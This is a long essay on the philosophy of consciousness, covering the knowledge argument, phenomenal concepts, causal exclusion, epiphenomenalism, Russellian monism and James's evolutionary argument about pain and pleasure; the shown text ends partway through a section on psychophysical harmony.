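The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published the other thought experiment in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and a black-and-white television she has learned everything physical there is to know about colour vision: how surfaces reflect light, what the eye does with it, what happens in the brain, and why people say "red" when they look at a tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns something, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson's argument was:

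1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact about colour vision that she did not know.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

People have come close to being in Mary's position. Knut Nordby, a contributor to the essay collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, was a colour-blind scientist who studied colour, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

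Mary may not know every physical fact. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar distinguishes the properties that physical theory describes from any underlying properties that physical objects may have. Mary learns only about the first kind from her books. If the underlying properties matter to experience, she could know all of physics without knowing everything physical. But Stoljar's suggestion is a version of Russellian monism, and many physicalists would not want to defend physicalism that way.

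Most critics have attacked the idea that Mary learns a new fact. Dennett denied that she learns anything. He suggested that we accept the story because we imagine her knowing a great deal rather than everything. In his version, her captors try to trick her by making the first coloured object she sees a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she already knows exactly how her nervous system reacts to blue and to yellow.

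The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis said that Mary gains abilities. She can now imagine red, remember it, and recognise it without instruments, much as someone can learn to ride a bicycle without learning new facts about bicycles. Mary surely does gain these abilities. Jackson objected that she also seems to learn something about other people, namely what everyone outside the room was experiencing while she read about them. It is difficult to see how gaining a skill could amount to learning this.

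Another proposal is that Mary's new knowledge resembles knowing what time it is or where one is. Someone with a perfect map may still be lost because they cannot point to the right place and think "I am here." On seeing the tomato, Mary can think "I am in this state now," where "this state" picks out a state of her brain. Chalmers argues in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006) that the comparison fails. The lost person's ignorance depends on their position, so an outside observer with complete knowledge of the world would know where that person is. But another scientist brought up in black and white could know every physical fact about Mary and still not know what seeing the tomato is like for her.

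Jackson eventually rejected his argument. He had originally held that felt qualities have no physical effects, but later decided that this conflicted with Mary's case. If she knows what red is like, it is because seeing red has affected her and left a memory. He became a physicalist and argued that she only seems to learn a new fact. On his new view, an experience of red represents the tomato as having a certain property, and we mistake this for a special property of the experience. Chalmers groups this answer with Dennett's, because both deny that there is a real gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. Jackson's change of mind does not refute the original argument. The philosopher Torin Alter has argued that the new answer fails, and in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* Chalmers calls the original argument basically sound.

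### An old fact in a new way

The most popular physicalist reply concedes more than Dennett did. It accepts that Mary gains knowledge when she sees the tomato, but holds that what she gains is a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero was a great orator can learn that Tully was a great orator, even though both beliefs are about the same fact. Philosophers call our ways of thinking about experiences from the inside phenomenal concepts, and the phenomenal concept strategy tries to explain the puzzles of consciousness by the peculiarities of these concepts.

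Brian Loar gave this reply its classic form in 1990. A hiker who knows no botany may recognise a certain kind of cactus and think of it as "one of those," while a botanist has a different, scientific concept of the same kind. A concept like the hiker's usually picks out its object through some further property, such as the way the cactus looks. Loar proposed that concepts of experiences involve no further property, because the experience itself serves as our way of thinking of it. If so, a physicalist need not worry that the concept of pain brings in an extra, non-physical property.

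Papineau's version starts from perception. When we see a bird, the brain activates a stored sensory pattern and attaches information to it, perhaps that birds of this sort migrate. We can use the same pattern to think about the experience of seeing the bird, but we attach different information, such as that the experience stops when we close our eyes or goes fuzzy when we are tired. So thinking about an experience in this way involves having it, or at least a version of it in imagination. Humans are not born with the pattern for red and have to see something red to acquire it, so Mary could not have the concept in her room, and her lessons could not give it to her.

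Papineau also uses this idea to explain why physicalism feels false. If I think about pain with a phenomenal concept, I have something like a twinge, but if I think about neurons, I feel nothing. The scientific way of thinking leaves out the pain in the sense that it does not produce any, and it is easy to conclude mistakenly that it leaves out the pain in the sense of being about something else. A thought can be about something without producing it, just as thinking about measles doesn't give anyone measles.

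*Response to Chalmers' "The Meta-Problem of Consciousness"* (Papineau, 2019) adds that the usual wording of the hard problem already assumes dualism, because asking how the brain gives rise to experience treats them as two things. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O does not give rise to water, because it is water. Papineau regards his kind of physicalism, on which experience is real but people have false beliefs about it, as the mainstream position. Keith Frankish thinks this position collapses into illusionism.

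### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers believes that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can work. C stands for the special features, such as Loar's recognitional concepts, that are supposed to explain why we face a gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. To help the physicalist, C has to explain why we face the gap, and physics has to be able to explain C. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of us that lacks C.

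If we can, then C raises the same problem that experience did. Nobody could tell from the physical facts alone why we have these features, so the strategy has replaced one explanatory gap with another.

If we cannot conceive of zombies without C, then zombies have C too. When Mary's zombie twin leaves her own black-and-white room, she becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now." But she doesn't learn anything like what Mary learns, because she has no experience of red to learn about. If she has C but lacks Mary's knowledge, C cannot explain that knowledge.

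To make the difference clearer, Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, and the other insists that it does. When humans have this argument, dualists and a posteriori physicalists agree that the one who insists is right, but in the zombie world the one who denies it seems to be right.

Papineau accepts both branches of the dilemma and thinks neither does any damage. Since phenomenal concepts contain experiences, we can think of the concepts in two ways, just as we can think of experiences in two ways. If we think of them from the inside, we can conceive of P without C. But the earlier explanation of the gap also applies to the concepts, because physical descriptions of a phenomenal concept do not produce the feeling it contains. Chalmers says that repeating the explanation leads to a regress or a circle. Papineau replies that he is happy to keep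 repeating it for as long as Chalmers keeps objecting.

If we think of the concepts in physical or functional terms, zombies do have them, and Papineau says that their philosophical lives would then mirror ours. Zombie Mary would have to leave her room to acquire a new concept, and she would be tempted by dualism for the same reasons we are. We can also imagine her as having no inner life, but this does not trouble Papineau, who thinks that we are imagining something impossible because any real physical duplicate of Mary would be conscious.

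A silicon duplicate is harder for him. He is inclined to think that it would be conscious too, because he suspects that experience is a matter of function, but he grants for the sake of argument that it might not be. It would then have states of another kind, which philosophers call "schmonscious," and he accepts that it would be related to those states just as we are related to our experiences. Chalmers says that this is not what we conceive of when we conceive of a zombie. We imagine a being with a far poorer inner life, with nothing in it that corresponds to knowing what red is like.

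Murillo-Lara raises another objection to Chalmers's claim about zombies. Zombies' situation differs from ours because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our situation requires sharing all our psychological attributes, then zombies could never share it, and the fact that they don't is no evidence that phenomenal concepts fail to explain anything.

Chalmers says that the master argument shows only that phenomenal concepts lend no support to a posteriori physicalism, not that the view is false. A physicalist could still accept that pain is a brain state and that nothing further explains why. Papineau's position is consistent throughout, but he relies on physicalism when he dismisses zombies as impossible, so a dualist has no reason to agree. His defence would be enough if there are independent reasons to believe that experience is physical. Physicalists usually cite causal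 closure and the effects that pain seems to have on what we do.

### The blind neuroscientist

The philosophers Philip Goff and Walter Veit continued the argument about Mary online in February 2026. Goff is a panpsychist, who thinks consciousness is a basic feature of matter everywhere. Veit collected the exchange in December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026).

Goff argued that a neuroscientist blind from birth will never know what it is like to see red, so science cannot tell her everything about that experience. Veit replied that she could learn something about colour experience by studying the physical processes, and surely more than a blind person who had read none of the research. He thought that Donald Griffin, who studied how bats navigate, understood what it is like to be a bat better than most of us do. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn the structure of colour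 experience, but asked whether she would know the quality of red.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out that the neuroscientist is blind for physical reasons, and that doctors might one day repair the damage so that she could see red. Another replied that nobody disputes this. It shows that experience depends on the brain, but the question was whether a scientific description contains all the information.

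Goff has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Veit shows that knowledge of experience comes in degrees, whereas Goff needs only one thing that the neuroscientist cannot learn from her books. But it doesn't follow that experience is non-physical, since Papineau would say that she lacks a concept, not a fact. Goff also needs to claim that a complete science would have to convey the quality of red to someone who has never seen it. It's not obvious why it should, since a theory of measles can be complete without causing symptoms in its readers.

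Veit also has a more general reply to Goff's claim that physical science does not reveal the inner nature of things. If Goff is right, Veit argues, then science has never fully explained anything, including things without consciousness. If science does sometimes explain what things fundamentally are, then it might do so for experience too. A panpsychist can accept the first option and say that physics describes only what matter does, but then consciousness no longer looks like a special failure of science. In *Is consciousness everywhere* (2026), Veit adds that he thinks it absurd to expect scientists to have solved consciousness in 50 years, when they do not yet fully understand a single neuron.

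### First-person facts

Chalmers, Goff and Papineau disagree about which properties exist, but they all assume that there is one world with one set of facts. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, suggest that this assumption may be the problem. They take the zombie thought experiment to show that a description of the world from no particular point of view leaves something out. Chalmers adds new properties to fill the gap, but a description that included them would still be from no particular point of view. DeBrota and List think the right response may be to accept irreducibly first-personal facts, which hold only from the standpoint of a particular subject.

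Their example is List at his desk. "Christian List is seeing a beige computer screen" is true for everybody. "I am seeing a beige computer screen" is true from his perspective and false for most readers of the paper. On the usual view, both sentences express the same fact, and "I" only shows who is speaking. A first-personal realist holds that they express two different facts.

This is hard to combine with the ordinary scientific picture, which DeBrota and List divide into three claims: there is only one world, the facts in it are consistent with one another, and facts hold outright, not merely relative to something. If at least two people are conscious, and each has first-personal facts, then "I am seeing a beige screen" is a fact for List, and "I am not seeing a beige screen" is a fact for someone else. Both facts cannot hold outright in one consistent world.

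So anyone who accepts such facts has to give up part of the ordinary picture of reality. The facts might hold only relative to a person, but a complete list of what is true relative to Christian, John and Alice still leaves out which of them I am. Reality as a whole might be inconsistent but made up of consistent fragments. Or there might be many subjective worlds, one for each conscious being. The only other option is that I am the only subject. DeBrota and List do not choose among these options, and they admit that giving up the ordinary picture for the sake of consciousness alone might seem ad hoc. They argue that quantum mechanics, under certain assumptions, gives similar reasons to question that picture, though they do not claim that either subject explains the other.

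The proposal captures something that a list of properties leaves out, but it is not clear that Mary was missing this. That I am the one seeing red is a fact about which point of view is mine. Mary seems to learn something about other people as well, since she finds out what tomatoes have looked like to everyone outside the room.

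## Whether experience can cause anything in a physical world

People take it for granted that pain makes them do things, such as hold a burned hand under the tap or wear an oven glove the next evening. Physicalists argue that if pain moves the body, and only physical things can move the body, then pain must be physical. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this idea into an argument that challenges both dualists and many physicalists.

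### The exclusion argument

The argument in Kim (2005), *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, rests on principles that most physicalists accept. Applied to the burn, it runs:

1. The feel of the burn is distinct from anything physical that happens in the nerves and brain.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and occurring at the same time also causes it, except in cases of genuine double causation.
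4. The movements that follow a burn are not routinely cases of double causation.
5. So the feel of the burn does not cause those movements.

The words "at the same time" in the third premise matter. The hot handle and the nerve signal can both cause the hand to move, because the handle acts through the signal. In double causation, two causes act at once and each is enough alone, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same instant and either would have killed him. Few people believe that every deliberate movement is caused this way. Even if it were, the hand would have gone to the tap without the pain.

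People who touch a hot stove pull the hand away before they feel any pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* points out, so the nerve signal causes that movement, not the pain. Running the hand under the tap is a better test of whether pain can cause action, because by then the hand hurts. But if causal closure holds, an unbroken chain of physical causes leads to this movement too. If the pain is something separate that accompanies one of those causes, there is nothing left for it to cause.

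Kim extends the argument to effects inside the mind. Suppose the pain makes the person dread the stove. The dread depends on a state of the brain, so to cause the dread the pain must cause that brain state, just as a painter can make a picture more beautiful only by changing the paint. But the brain state already has a sufficient physical cause. On this argument, there is a single physical process, and the pain and the dread accompany successive stages of it. Kim compares them to the shadows of a moving car, which follow one another without one causing the next.

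This version of the exclusion argument is aimed at non-reductive physicalists, who say that mental properties depend wholly on physical ones but are not identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the dominant view. Its defenders usually reply that such closely related causes do not compete. Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, compares the relation to that between scarlet and red. If a driver stops because a light is scarlet, the driver also stops because it is red, and nobody thinks the stop was caused twice.

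The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober defend a similar answer with an example about mice. To find out whether the length of a mouse's tail affects its offspring's tails, a scientist can cut the tail and leave the genes alone. The offspring's tails are no shorter, so the parent's tail has no effect on them. If a brain state cannot exist without pain, nobody could run the same test by removing the pain and keeping the brain state. Shapiro and Sober conclude that it makes no sense to demand that pain have an effect beyond those of the brain state.

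The answer works only if the brain state is tied to pain as tightly as scarlet is tied to red. We can see why a scarlet thing has to be red. But if zombies are possible, the brain state could occur without the pain, and the hand would still go to the tap.

### Beliefs, decisions and pains

"The mind makes things happen" can mean that thoughts and decisions cause actions, or that the way a state feels causes something. The exclusion argument is much less of a problem for the first claim than for the second.

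Kim holds that we can define beliefs and desires by what they do. The belief that the handle is hot is, roughly, a state that sight or memory produces and that makes a person who wants to avoid a burn reach for a glove. If a brain state plays this role in someone, that person has the belief by being in that state. The belief therefore has all the effects of the brain state, and there is no second cause to exclude.

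The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with an imaginary "pump epiphenomenalist," who argues that pumps never move fluids because their blades and pistons do. The blades and pistons do move the fluid, but a set of parts that moves fluid in that way is a pump. Similarly, a decision to put on a glove can cause the hand to reach for it even though neurons produce the movement. So even if feelings do nothing, people's decisions could still make a difference. Experimenters have tried to answer the separate question of whether the conscious part of a decision comes early enough to start the action.

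The pump comparison fails for pain if the way pain feels is not defined by what pain does. Kim thinks it is not, because two people's experiences of red and green could be swapped and still play the same roles. He does not need to assume that zombies are possible.

Even so, Kim thinks the qualities of experience play some causal role. A driver has to tell red lights from green ones, so the difference between the two experiences matters, even if it does not matter which of them looks which way. According to the publisher's summary, Princeton University Press' *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim holds that such similarities and differences show up in behaviour and are in principle reducible. He thinks only the intrinsic quality of an experience cannot be reduced, which is why he calls physicalism near enough to the truth. A review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physicalism,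 Or Something Near Enough*, objects that he never explains why this quality must be non-physical, since it might depend on the physical in some weaker way that a physicalist could accept.

### Pain as a brain state

Identity theorists reject the first premise. Papineau argues that the effects people attribute to conscious causes have full physical causes, and that it would be absurd for them to be caused twice. He concludes that the conscious causes must be part of the physical ones. If pain is a certain pattern of brain activity, and that pattern moves the hand to the tap, then pain moves the hand to the tap.

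Even if every pain is a physical event, its painfulness might not cause anything. A red brick breaks a window because of its weight and speed, and its colour contributes nothing. Similarly, a brain event might be both painful and electrical, but have its effects only because it is electrical. Donald Davidson, who identified mental events with physical events but denied that strict laws connect the two kinds, faced this objection. To avoid it, an identity theorist has to say that hurting is itself a physical property.

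The main difficulty with identifying pain with a brain property is that nobody can see why that property should hurt. Kim believes that the usual arguments for such identities fail and that we may never have good grounds for accepting one. Papineau would answer that the causal argument gives us those grounds, and that the identity seems false, though it is true, because we think of pain through a phenomenal concept. His case is strongest when compared with what people have to accept if they deny that pain is a brain property.

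### Interactionism

Interactionist dualists reject the second premise. René Descartes proposed that the non-physical mind affects the body by causing small changes in the pineal gland. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed him on how an immaterial soul could move a body, and Kim thinks he never found an effective reply. Interactionists can still hold that pain is non-physical and that it makes people act.

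The view that a feeling can move the hand without a sufficient physical cause conflicts with science, because it implies that somewhere in the brain an event occurs that its physical causes do not account for. Howell points out that chemists and physicists would then be wrong as well as neuroscientists, since neurons obey the laws of biochemistry.

Some modern interactionists use quantum mechanics, which usually predicts only the probabilities of different outcomes, to explain how the mind could affect matter. On some interpretations, a process called collapse selects one outcome, and they suggest that consciousness causes collapse. This would not break any established law if the outcomes followed the standard probabilities. But then the pain could not make the hand any more likely to go to the tap than those probabilities allow. If feelings did change the odds, physicists could in principle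 detect the change, but there is no accepted evidence of one.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, suggests that people's claims to be conscious may have an explanation that does not involve quantum collapse. If a person says "I am conscious" in the outcome that collapse selects, they would arguably say it in many of the other possible outcomes too.

### Huxley's steam whistle

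Epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion of the exclusion argument, at least for feelings. The view's best-known image comes from the English biologist T. H. Huxley (1874), whose *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* compares an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine but has no influence on its machinery. He thought the same was true of people. In his view, an act of will is the "symbol" in consciousness of the brain state that causes the action.

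Some of his evidence came from frogs that could still hop and swim after experimenters had removed parts of their brains. He also described Sergeant F, a soldier who had suffered a head wound and had periodic spells in which he seemed unconscious. During one spell, F began writing a letter on a stack of paper. An investigator kept pulling away the top sheet, and F kept writing on the next one, until the fifth sheet held only his signature. F then went through the motions of rereading the letter and made corrections on the otherwise blank page where the words would have been.

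Huxley admitted that nobody could prove F was unconscious. If he was, the case shows that some elaborate behaviour can happen without experience, but not that experience never does anything. F also failed at simple things, such as noticing a tobacco pouch held in front of his eyes. These failures don't prove that experience was needed, because F seems to have lacked access to the information as well, as Block argued about blindsight. So the better case for epiphenomenalism comes from causal closure, together with the belief that feelings are not physical.

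Many people find the view absurd because they think they can tell that pain makes them act. Epiphenomenalists answer that nobody observes that causation directly. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. In the same way, brain activity might cause both the pain and the hand's movement to the tap.

Epiphenomenalism has the strange consequence that pain plays no part in making a person say "That hurt." Critics ask how anyone could know about feelings that have no effects, and how natural selection could have matched good and bad feelings so well to what helps and harms us. Pain could still matter if epiphenomenalism were true, because suffering could be terrible for the person who suffers even if it had no effect on what they did.

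### Russellian monism

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell noticed that physics describes how things change but "is silent" about what changes. Physicists describe an electron's charge by how the electron attracts and repels other things, and its mass by how it resists acceleration. A glass has a similar disposition to break when dropped, because of how its molecules bond. Some philosophers infer that something must also underlie charge and mass, and they call these underlying properties quiddities.

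According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, Russellian monists also hold that quiddities are relevant to consciousness and may at least partly constitute it. Some are panpsychists, who think that quiddities are very simple experiences, so there may be something it is like to be an electron. Others are panprotopsychists, who think that quiddities are not experiences but can make up experiences in the right arrangement. Panprotopsychism does not entail that electrons feel anything.

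Russellian monism gives experience a causal role without adding a force to the brain. On this view, physicists can correctly describe every step from the burn to the tap in physical terms, and experience, or what makes it up, does the causing at each step. As Howell explains, a Russellian monist can accept that physics is closed and still deny that the properties physics describes could cause anything, or even exist, without quiddities.

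Howell nevertheless argues that the feel itself has no effect. Suppose the quality of red underlies negative charge in our world, while in another possible world the quality of green underlies it, and the laws there treat green as ours treat red. Matter moves the same way in both worlds, so which quality underlies the charge seems to make no difference to the motion.

Torin Alter and Sam Coleman reject this kind of argument in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, where they respond to a version on which Russellian monism is no better off than epiphenomenalism. One reply is that causes do not generally have to produce their effects in every possible world. When a match lights paper, we do not call the match idle just because something else could have lit the paper under other laws of nature.

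This reply shows that the quality causes something, but Howell also wants it to do so because of how it feels. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch tries to meet this demand by arguing that phenomenal states are causal powers by nature. If she is right, no other feeling could take the place of pain. But her view requires a strong claim about what feelings are, and Howell's imagined worlds make sense only if that claim is false.

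### The combination problem

A more familiar objection concerns how small experiences could add up to a human one. William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, distinguishes several difficulties for panpsychism. The existence of a hundred tiny subjects does not seem to guarantee that a further subject exists, such as a person. Physics has only a handful of fundamental properties, which suggests only a handful of basic qualities, yet people experience a vast range of colours, smells and pains. The structure of what we see also looks nothing like the structure of the brain.

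The problem matters for causation because human pain has to get its effects from the tiny experiences that make it up. If a human experience were something extra that new laws of nature produced whenever tiny experiences combined, the exclusion argument would apply to it again. Panpsychism also faces a version of the zombie argument, because we can apparently conceive of a world with all the same physical facts and tiny experiences in which no human being feels anything. Panpsychists who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable cannot easily dismiss this argument.

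Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, answers that every theory has to explain some kinds of mental combination, such as how the parts of an experience form a unified whole. She suggests that we don't know certain key facts about how this happens. This ignorance is a reasonable excuse for not having a solution, but it gives no reason to think that tiny experiences can combine.

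In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Coleman prefers to start with qualities that nobody experiences, so that there are no small subjects to merge. He then has to explain how subjects arise from things that are not subjects. Chalmers regards this as a substantial challenge too, and judges that no proposed solution to the combination problem has yet gained much support.

### Realizationism

Chalmers developed another proposal while working on the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Saying things like "I can't see how pain could be physical" is behaviour, and he expects that scientists can explain it by mechanisms, without mentioning consciousness. This raises the question of how consciousness is related to those mechanisms.

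Chalmers calls one answer correlationism, the view that consciousness accompanies the mechanisms but contributes nothing to them. He prefers realizationism, the view that consciousness carries out the mechanisms, or at least helps to. He compares this to the way a computational explanation of behaviour can leave out neurons, although neurons do the computing. A scientist's diagram of how information about a burn reaches memory and speech could be correct without mentioning feeling, even if feeling is what passes the information on at one of the steps. Chalmers is attracted to a version in which experience plays this role in all access consciousness, that is, wherever information is available for reasoning and report.

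Realizationism does not by itself explain how experience comes to carry out the computation. It needs a theory such as interactionism or Russellian monism to do that, and it inherits the problems of whichever theory it uses. Some physicalists can adopt it too, for example by saying that consciousness is a biological process that carries out the computation. Chalmers concedes that it is hard to see how consciousness could play exactly the role required.

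He also admits that a sense of coincidence remains. If something without feeling could play the same causal role, people would still say "That hurt," so it seems to be luck that the words are true when we say them. A strong version of Mørch's view would remove the luck, because only experience could play that role. But then zombies, creatures that work exactly as we do but feel nothing, would be impossible, and a dualist who accepted this could no longer use them to argue against physicalism.

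## Whether natural selection could have shaped feelings

Burns hurt, and eating when hungry is pleasant. If feelings affect what animals do, natural selection can explain why these feelings suit their causes, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have been less likely to survive. If feelings have no physical effects, as epiphenomenalists believe, selection could not have favoured one feeling over another. The American psychologist and philosopher William James used this contrast to argue against epiphenomenalism in 1879, and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Philosophers still disagree about whether his argument works.

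### James's argument

James was responding to Huxley and others in a controversy over frogs that still seemed to act with purpose after physiologists cut off their heads. As Klein recounts in *Consciousness Is Motor*, some took this as a sign that the spinal cord was conscious, while others, like Huxley, turned to epiphenomenalism.

James pointed out that starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds and poison nearly always feel bad, while food, rest and a sound body feel good. He knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they all involved things that are not vital or that people react to differently. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, he wrote, would hold its head under water and live only "four or five minutes". But if pleasure and pain do nothing, James saw no reason why burning could not feel delightful and breathing agonizing. The animal would still pull away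 from the fire, because its nerves alone would cause the movement.

The philosopher William Robinson is not convinced that the argument defeats epiphenomenalism, but he calls it formidable. As Robinson (2014) sets it out in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, it runs roughly:

1. Things that benefit us are mostly pleasant, and things that harm us are mostly unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
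3. If they do have effects, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the hypothesis that they have effects is the better one.

### The by-product reply

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a simpler argument in 1978. "If Huxley had been right, mind would be useless," he wrote, and a useless thing could not have evolved by natural selection. The argument is valid, but useless features often evolve. C. D. Broad anticipated this reply in 1925, and Frank Jackson made it famous in 1982, when he was still a dualist. In Jackson's example, a polar bear's coat is heavy only because a warm coat has to be thick. Experience might likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes.

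This reply answers Popper but only partly answers James. It explains how useless feelings could exist, but not why the brain process that makes us avoid burns produces pain instead of delight.

### Signs of adaptation

In *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, Klein (2019) argues that James had already considered evolutionary by-products. James thought extreme fear of heights was one, because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good to a species well suited to climbing. He said much the same about seasickness and the love of music. Klein infers that James expected an adaptation to be nearly universal and well designed, and argues that the pleasures and pains connected with survival meet this standard.

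Biologists still treat complexity and precision as evidence of adaptation. Birds' eyes contain a structure called the pecten, which is full of blood vessels. Biologists believed it was an adaptation before they had a good idea of what it did, because it was too complex to be an accident. Klein finds comparable complexity in human pain, drawing on a catalogue by James's contemporary Grant Allen that ranges from chapped lips to gallstones and frozen feet. The order of severity hardly varies between people or cultures. For example, almost everyone would rather lose a hair than break a leg.

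Klein illustrates precision with the Australian triggerplant. When an insect lands on the flower, a column swings up and dabs the insect with pollen, which works only if the column and petals have the right size and shape. Pain is precise because worse injuries generally hurt more. Bodily needs also have their own feelings, so dehydration makes us want water and a shortage of sodium makes us crave salt. Klein concludes that selection probably shaped these feelings. It could have done so only if they affected survival, so he thinks epiphenomenalism is probably false.

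Epiphenomenalists can accept most of this. They can say that selection built a precise system of alarm signals in the brain, and that a law of nature makes stronger alarms feel worse. The pattern of pains would then be as complex and precise as the pattern of alarms, even though selection had acted only on the alarms. They would still have to explain why strong alarms feel bad instead of good, so Klein's evidence leaves James's question open.

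### Six ways to match feelings with things

Robinson and Joseph Corabi have argued that James's opponents are not the only ones who cannot answer it. Most physicalists and interactionists also lack an explanation of why pain goes with harm. A toy example, with made-up numbers, shows why. Suppose there are only three feelings and three kinds of thing an animal can meet, and each feeling goes with exactly one kind of thing. There are six possible pairings:

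| Pairing | Harmful things | Beneficial things | Neutral things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ours) | pain | pleasure | neutral feeling |
| 2 | pleasure | pain | neutral feeling |
| 3 | pain | neutral feeling | pleasure |
| 4 | neutral feeling | pleasure | pain |
| 5 | pleasure | neutral feeling | pain |
| 6 | neutral feeling | pain | pleasure |

If nothing favours one pairing of brain states with feelings over another, ours has a probability of 1/6. Epiphenomenalism doesn't change that probability, because it specifies only that brain states produce feelings, not which states produce which feelings.

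If interactionism is true, feelings also cause behaviour, but that leaves open what pain in particular causes. Suppose the laws of nature made pain attract animals and pleasure repel them. Selection would then favour animals that felt pain when they ate, since they would eat more, and this would produce pairing 2. For each way of assigning avoidance, approach and indifference to the three feelings, selection would produce a different pairing. Selection adapts animals to the laws but does not affect what the laws are, so the probability of our pairing is still 1/6.

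Physicalists say that pain is a brain state, but nobody could tell just by thinking about pain that it would turn out to be the brain state that makes animals avoid things. So this general claim also leaves the probability at 1/6.

Adding details to any of the theories can raise the probability to 1. A physicalist can say that pain is the state that causes avoidance, and an interactionist can say that pain causes avoidance. But an epiphenomenalist can equally say that whatever causes avoidance also produces pain. Suppose someone initially thinks physicalism and epiphenomenalism are equally likely, and divides each into six equally likely versions, one for each pairing, so that each version has a probability of 1/12. Learning that pairing 1 is the actual one rules out five versions of each theory, and the remaining two are still equally likely.

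Physicalists may answer that if pain is a certain brain state, it could not have been anything else, so the match was no accident. Corabi replies, as reported in Mørch's *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, that an explanation should help us to expect what it explains. Believing that everything that happens is necessary would not help someone predict any particular event.

The objection fails against a physicalist who thinks "pain" simply means a state that makes us avoid things, because on that definition James had no puzzle to solve. Mørch accepts this, but thinks most people do not mean this by "pain". This disagreement is very close to the one about zombies, so the evolutionary argument is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who has already taken a side about zombies.

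Corabi concludes in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* that the argument fails. Robinson is more moderate. He agrees that it supports physicalism less than people sometimes suppose, but thinks epiphenomenalists still have to explain the match or show that their rivals cannot explain it either.

### Feelings that act because of how they feel

Mørch accepts the objection to the standard theories but thinks her phenomenal powers view escapes it. On this view, pain makes us try to avoid it simply because it feels bad, and pleasure makes us pursue it because it feels good. No separate law connects the feeling with the effort.

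Mørch imagines a woman, Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and does not know that people avoid it. Doctors cure her, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that pain will make anyone who feels it try to escape it, unless they have some other motive. If pain acts only through how it feels, it is very hard to imagine the same feeling making someone want more of it.

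If this is right, selection can explain the rest, because animals that feel pain when something harms them will try to get away, and will do better than animals that feel pain when they eat. In the toy example, the probability of our pairing rises from 1/6 to about 1. Someone who initially gave equal credence to Mørch's view and one of its general rivals should then give hers 6/7. She also needs only one principle, instead of a separate law for each feeling.

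Critics can point to people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients say they feel pain but do not mind it. Mørch replies that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that these patients lack the second. This answers the objection but limits her claim to the unpleasant part. Some philosophers think an experience is unpleasant because we dislike it. If they are right, it is hardly surprising that we try to avoid unpleasant experiences, and Maya's prediction does not require feelings to have any special power.

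Another worry is that evolution may have made us associate pain with avoidance so strongly that we cannot imagine one without the other. Mørch replies that we can do so quite easily, as long as we don't assume that pain acts through how it feels. The reply is fair, but it relies heavily on what people find they can imagine.

At most, Mørch's view predicts that pain makes us try to avoid it, not that trying to move a hand will move it. She concedes this and takes it as a background assumption that our efforts succeed, which she says no rival view explains either. The philosopher John Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James but argues that Mørch's account also needs the self to have certain causal powers. A defender of this version would then have to say what the self is and how its powers fit with causal closure.

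Mørch thinks her view may conflict with physicalism, since nothing in physics seems to have a quality whose effects we could predict from a single encounter. She suggests combining her view with Russellian monism, the view that experience, or something like it, underlies the properties that physics describes. That might preserve causal closure, but it raises the problem of how tiny experiences could combine into a human one.

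### Psychophysical harmony

Some philosophers now treat the match James described as one example of a wider pattern. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett point out that experiences often give us reasons to do what we in fact do. Pain is a reason to avoid something, and people in pain avoid it. Seeing a ball is a reason to believe something round is there, and people curve their hands to catch it. Our descriptions of experience also tend to be true. We say red looks more like orange than like green, and it does.

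They don't think a common cause in the brain is enough to explain this. They imagine a machine that prints a word each time it makes a sound. If it always crunches just before it prints "HIGH", one mechanism could cause both, and there is nothing more to explain. But if it makes a high-pitched noise before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD", we would want to know why the words fit the sounds.

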